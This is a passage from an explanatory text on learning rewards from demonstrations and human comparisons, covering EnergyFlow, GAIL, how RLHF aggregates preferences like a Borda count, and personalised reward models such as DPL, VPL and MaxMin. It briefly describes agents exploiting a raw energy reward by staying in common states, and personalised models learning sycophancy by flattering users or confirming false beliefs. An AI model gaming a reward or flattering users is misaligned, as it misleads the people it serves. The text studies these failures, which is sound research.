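The energy can correctly rank the actions within each state, but it leaves an unknown constant for every state, so it does not show which states the demonstrator prefers. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this constant can change which policy is best over a sequence of actions.

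EnergyFlow imitates demonstrations well. On five simulated robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy, 89.6% for a flow policy and 69.8% for IQ-Learn, the IRL method that IRLEED builds on. These success rates don't show whether the robot reproduced every demonstrated way of doing each task.

Ji and colleagues then trained new agents on two of the tasks, using the energy as a reward. The raw energy worked poorly, apparently because agents could earn it by staying in common states. Subtracting the average energy of random actions in the same state brought performance close to that of a detailed hand-written reward, and adding a signal for completing the task helped further. The energy therefore helped new agents learn the same task in the same environment. In another test, the researchers moved the robot's starting position,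 and EnergyFlow's success rate fell less than those of the diffusion and flow policies. This tested the learned policy, and the environment still responded to actions in the same way.

A model can reproduce every behaviour and still misrepresent the drivers' goals, as a pooled reward does. Suppose half the drivers at the junction need to turn left and half need to turn right because they are going to two different places. A diffusion policy can reproduce both turns perfectly, but the energy depends only on how probable each turn is, so both turns get the same value, as if every driver were indifferent between them. If the drivers were all going to the same office by equally good routes, the data would be identical and the equal values would be correct. Distinguishing these cases would require data on which turns came from the same driver, or where the drivers ended up.

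Some related work takes the goal from a source other than the demonstrations. *Implicit Behavior Coordination from Sub-Task Demonstrations by Exploiting Overlap-Induced Multimodality* (2026) trains a flow policy on separate demonstrations of moving to a place and putting something down. Where the two overlap, the policy generates both kinds of action, and a separate reward for reaching the final state indicates which is worth taking.

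*Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) starts from suboptimal demonstrations and gives more weight to those with a high reward. If a good action makes up 10% of the data and has 20 times the weight of the alternative, the new policy chooses it 69% of the time. In both papers, varied demonstrations give the robot more options, but the designers supply the reward used to choose between them.

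### When imitation is enough

Ho and Ermon observe that researchers often judge an inferred reward by the behaviour it produces. If only the behaviour is needed, it makes sense to learn it directly, as their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does. On the harder of their nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a humanoid robot, it matched the expert at every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as much time in the environment as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

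A traffic simulator is a good use for such a model. The simulated cars should overtake on both sides in realistic proportions, and the careless drivers should stay careless. Nobody needs to know why the original drivers behaved as they did, as long as the simulated roads are similar to the recorded ones.

A car that drives for a particular passenger also has to choose between the behaviours it has learned. With InfoGAIL, a person has to make this choice by setting the code, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) points out. That may be fine if the passenger only wants to pick a driving style. Triple-GAIL's selector chooses automatically, but it picks what the recorded drivers tended to do in similar traffic, which may not be what this passenger wants.

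Li and colleagues accept that imitation is also a poor way to improve on the demonstrators. In one of their experiments, the car travelled slightly further before crashing than the human driver did (1,227 compared with 1,204), but they had added a reward for speed and had not used a code. To write that reward, they had to know part of the driver's goal already.

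## Do reward models for many users work in language models?

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models infer a reward function from people's judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score r. They assume, as in T-REX, which learns from ranked attempts, that people choose according to the Boltzmann model with b = 1, and they fit the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, makes the same assumption but trains the language model directly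 on the comparisons.

RLHF shares some problems with learning from demonstrations, such as confusing people who care more with people who choose more carefully. It avoids others because the learner knows which two options the person saw, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. But one comparison contains far less information than a whole driving demonstration, and developers usually combine comparisons from many people without recording who made which. Researchers can also fit a language model's reward to demonstrations, as in the arithmetic experiment where each demonstrator knew one tool.

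### How a single reward counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when something influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They call it hidden context. It can be the identity of the person choosing, their mood, or the instructions they received. They prove that a single reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, which is also a well-known voting rule:

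BC(A) = average over B of P(A over B)

P(A over B) is the share of all choices between A and B that favour A. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer X, valuing it at 1 and Y at 0, while 40% strongly prefer Y, valuing it at 10 and X at 0. Suppose also that everyone always chooses the response they prefer. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than Y, and a language model that maximises this score always gives X. Yet the average utility to users is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for X and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for Y.

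Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

Mistakes can improve the result, because people make fewer of them when they care more. If everyone follows the Boltzmann model with b = 1, the majority picks X only 73.1% of the time, while the minority almost always picks Y. X then wins 43.9% of comparisons, so Y gets the higher reward. But this effect is limited, because the minority can't pick Y more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. If the majority preferred X by 2 instead of 1, X would win 52.8% of comparisons and get the higher reward,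 although its average utility would be only 1.2.

Adding a third response can change the winner. Suppose again that users make no mistakes, and that 60% rank the responses X, Y, Z while 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 0.6. Y loses to X but always beats Z, so its average is 0.7 and it gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF can fail to select an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as happens to X here. In this example Y has a higher average utility than X, but it wins only because Z happened to be available.

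How often each response appears in the comparisons also affects how the responses are ranked. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with two types of user and three responses, in which raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper also analyses a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The answer that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of every political group.

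The people who supply comparisons can manipulate a Borda count, just as voters can. In the example with three responses, the majority could return X to first place by claiming to prefer Z to Y. That would reduce Y's average to 0.4, below X's 0.6.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. RLHF ranks them correctly if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because a few students care far more about one response than everyone else does.

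Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility developers can lose. Utilities range from 0 to 1, and users follow the Boltzmann model with precision β. If each user supplies one comparison, then for every method there is a population in which the best possible average utility is at least

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

times what the method achieves. At β = 5, people with the strongest possible preference pick their favourite 99.3% of the time, and the ratio is 2.5. Even the best method may therefore deliver only 40% of the available utility.

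RLHF can do worse. Its ratio can reach roughly β, and can grow exponentially with β when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, about β/2. It looks for a policy whose responses people would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy. These figures are worst cases, and real populations may lose much less.

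### Why people disagree

Combining everyone's choices would be reasonable if people disagreed mainly through carelessness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people judged each pair of responses. They found real differences of preference in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They then took small samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, sometimes with several causes for one pair:

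| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements are reasonable. The best explanation of Schrödinger's cat, for example, is different for a physicist and a teenager. But standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every person's label rather than just the majority's.

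When people split evenly over a pair, anonymous comparisons can't show whether they are guessing, firmly divided or indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues show that asking people the same question twice can reveal stable disagreement. They also prove that, for any two of these explanations, a test that uses only anonymous comparisons is wrong at least half the time under one of them. Developers who have only these comparisons therefore can't reliably decide whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the model or ask people what they meant.

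### Four alternatives to a single reward

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of rewards. In one version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When someone prefers A to B, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose A's mean is 2 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 92% of choices will favour A, and if both are 3, it predicts 68%. Another version divides the possible rewards into steps and gives each step a probability.

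A developer can use the spread to be cautious, for example by training the language model on the lowest percentile of each distribution instead of the mean. But DPL treats the rewards of A and B as independent. It can show that people disagree about A, but it can't show that the people who like A dislike B, or what any particular user wants.

Variational preference learning (VPL) tries to infer what each user wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent a user by a latent variable z, a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder q, looks at a few of the user's comparisons and estimates a distribution over z. Another network gives each response a reward r(A, z). Training maximises

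E[ log P(choice | z) ] − KL( q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z) )

where the average is over values of z drawn from the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards predicting the user's choices. The second keeps the estimate of z close to a fixed starting distribution p(z), so the encoder claims to know something about the user only if that improves the predictions. This resembles PEMIRL, the method that infers a demonstrator's task from one demonstration, except that z stands for a person.

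Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z could produce rewards on very different scales, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. They therefore replaced each response's reward with the probability that the user would prefer it to another response from the data, which is in effect a separate Borda count for each user. All rewards then lie between 0 and 1, but they no longer show whether one user cares more than another.

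A mixture model uses a small number of reward functions. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture model with expectation-maximisation, as in the example of drivers who want opposite things, but assigns each user entirely to the reward model that best explains their choices.

A softer version blends several reward outputs, often called heads:

r(A, user) = Σ wₖ(user)·rₖ(A)

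All users share the heads rₖ, and a routing rule sets the weights wₖ for each user. The reward model in *FaST* (2025) has a similar form. It scores responses on shared features and learns only how much each user values each feature, so it estimates few numbers per person.

These models describe several rewards, but a developer may still want one language model for everyone. Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin objective looks for the policy that is best for the worst-off group:

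max over π of min over u of E_π[ rᵤ ] − β·KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where rᵤ is the reward of group u, π₀ is the original language model, and β here is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. In the example with X and Y, ignore the penalty and suppose that the model gives X with probability q. The majority then gets q on average and the minority gets 10(1 − q). The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 10/11, so the model gives X 91% of the time and both groups get 0.91. A policy that always gave Y would have an average utility of 4, but the majority would get nothing.

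### Tests with real and simulated users

Recent benchmarks show smaller gains from personalisation than the original papers did. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built 2,830 pairs of responses to questions from different users. One response in each pair covers what that user wanted to know and the other deliberately avoids it. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy and relevance, although the rejected responses scored slightly lower. The table shows how often different reward models scored the right response higher:

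| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, fine-tuned | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| VPL, fine-tuned | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| InternLM2-7B, a generic reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

VPL beat the single reward by 6 to 10 percentage points in two subjects and did slightly worse in the third. A reward model without personalisation did better than both. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what individual users want and what people generally consider a good answer. The test also put VPL at a disadvantage by including only one question per user, since VPL normally learns from several. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it had also written the responses.

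Giving the generic reward models a user's past questions made them less accurate. They did better when a separate model first used those questions to predict what the user would want from the answer. The past questions therefore contain useful information, but a reward model can't use it well without being trained to.

Higher accuracy on the benchmark doesn't guarantee better responses. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by accuracy, then ranked them again by how well a small language model satisfied users' requirements after training with each one. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.37, although it was lower for older personalised benchmarks.

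*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations from 50 people. Language models extracted facts about each person, people picked out the relevant ones, and language models then wrote responses that took those facts into account. Human judges still rated 54.6% of these personalised responses no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges rated the personalised responses higher than people did, and some preferred responses that explicitly mentioned the user's interests. Reward models trained on the human ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The human judges were not the people in the conversations, who might have rated the responses differently.

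*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested its method with real people, who expressed their own preferences by comparing 5 or 10 pairs of responses about food, or 10 or 20 pairs of images. The method used their answers to choose for them from 20 responses or 40 images. The advantage it had shown with simulated users carried over to real ones. This is encouraging, but choosing from so few options is easier than learning a reward that works for any future question.

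Estimates of how much data each user must supply vary. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a person's preferences from their earlier choices. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, it was right 59.8% of the time with one earlier choice per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference. Adding information from 50 typical user profiles, or prototypes, raised accuracy to 74.3%, an increase smaller than the margin of error. The prototypes helped more clearly on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their own conversations with language models, where they raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.5%.

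Other methods need more data from each user. *FaST* found that its reward model stayed accurate on one dataset with as few as 16 examples per user, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 comparisons for each new user in one of its tests. A few comparisons may show that someone likes short answers, but they are unlikely to show what that person would want from medical advice if none of them were about medicine.

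The earlier tests with simulated users produced much larger gains. Poddar and colleagues created two users from a dataset that scores responses separately on different qualities. One user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the two disagreed. A single reward model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, no better than guessing, while VPL predicted 74.7%. With four users and four qualities, the accuracies were 53.5% and 61.5%.

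Poddar and colleagues had created the users, so they could also check what z represented. It separated the two users into clear clusters, so VPL had found the difference between their goals rather than just a way to predict their choices. In simulated robot tasks, policies trained on VPL's rewards also reached the places that different users wanted. Real people rarely differ in just one way that a researcher knows in advance, which may be why the gains are smaller in the later benchmark.

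Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with conflicting preferences, and trained a single reward model on different mixtures of them:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The single reward was worse than guessing for the minority once the other group was twice as large. The mixture sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. With the same two groups, a language model trained with MaxMin beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A model trained on a single reward with a 10 to 1 majority beat the original 55.1% and 45.1% of the time, respectively.

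The tests of DPL used real human labels, but the hidden context was the instruction people had been given. In one half of the dataset they had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in reward depended on the response itself rather than on hidden context. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the two combined. DPL therefore detected the conflict between the two instructions without information about which one applied.

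They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. One version of DPL did so 32.1% of the time with the average reward, but 13.4% with the lowest percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A reward model that uses the lowest percentile can therefore avoid answers that some people strongly reject, without data on who those people are.

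### Flattery, privacy and mistaken preferences

A model that learns what each user likes may learn to flatter them or agree with their false beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user consistently prefers responses that confirm a conspiracy theory, an accurate personalised reward will favour such responses. Similarly, one of Poddar and colleagues' simulated users cares only about helpfulness, and a model that serves this user will give up honesty whenever it conflicts with helpfulness.

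*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests using one policy for everyone where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Developers could personalise length, formatting and technical level, which account for much of the disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, and keep the facts the same for everyone. That would help, but someone has to decide which preferences count as style, and refusing a dangerous request clearly isn't a matter of style. A shared reward doesn't prevent flattery either, because if most people prefer responses that agree with them, those responses will have the highest Borda count.

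Personalisation also requires information about individuals. Poddar and colleagues reply that VPL needs only a user's answers to two to eight questions, not their age, income or background. This is an advantage over systems that search old conversations. But a value of z that predicts what someone wants is itself personal information, and it may reveal things the user never meant to disclose. Zhang, Liu and August argue that users should control what a system remembers about them and when it uses it.

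Personalised models may also mistake errors for preferences. Someone who can't spot false claims in long answers may choose the longer answer every time. VPL would infer that this user likes long answers, and would correctly predict their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this problem, and giving each person a separate reward function doesn't solve it.

The learner can also make mistakes. Zhang, Liu and August found that 53.9% of the facts human judges had doubted were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. In a small test, having a second model flag unsupported claims for the first model to revise raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. Such a check can establish whether the conversation supports the claim that someone prefers long answers, but not whether they would still prefer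 them if they knew about the errors.

### Whose reward should the model follow?

Often a model can give each user the kind of answer that user prefers. It can't do so if it has no information about who is asking, or if the answer affects other people, as with a request for help making a weapon. In those cases the developer has to combine people's rewards, even if the model has learned each one correctly.

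*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that developers have more control over the reward RLHF recovers if they record who made each choice. They can then weight people's labels differently to recover any weighted average of those people's rewards. If the labels are anonymous, developers can obtain at most one reward, no matter which questions they ask.

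Different reasonable ways of combining rewards can give different answers. In the example with X and Y, a majority vote always chooses X, maximizing average utility chooses Y, and MaxMin chooses X 91% of the time. *MPO* (2025) shows that MaxMin is related to a weighted sum of rewards whose weights make the result as low as possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always good, because serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

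MaxMin also depends on the absolute level of each group's utilities, which comparisons can't reveal. Suppose we add 10 to the minority's utility for both responses, so that they value X at 10 and Y at 20. They will make the same choices as before, but the majority is now worse off than the minority whichever response the model gives, so MaxMin always gives X. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, avoids this problem. Every other way of combining rewards can rank responses differently for two sets of rewards that explain the same comparisons. The paper recommends the ordinary average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

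Averaging utilities still requires a common scale, and comparisons, like demonstrations, don't supply one. The minority may value Y at 10 and choose with b = 1, or value it at 1 and choose with b = 10. In the first case Y's average utility is 4, which makes it clearly the better response, but in the second it is 0.4, below X's 0.6. To choose between X and Y, the developer has to assume something about how much the minority cares.
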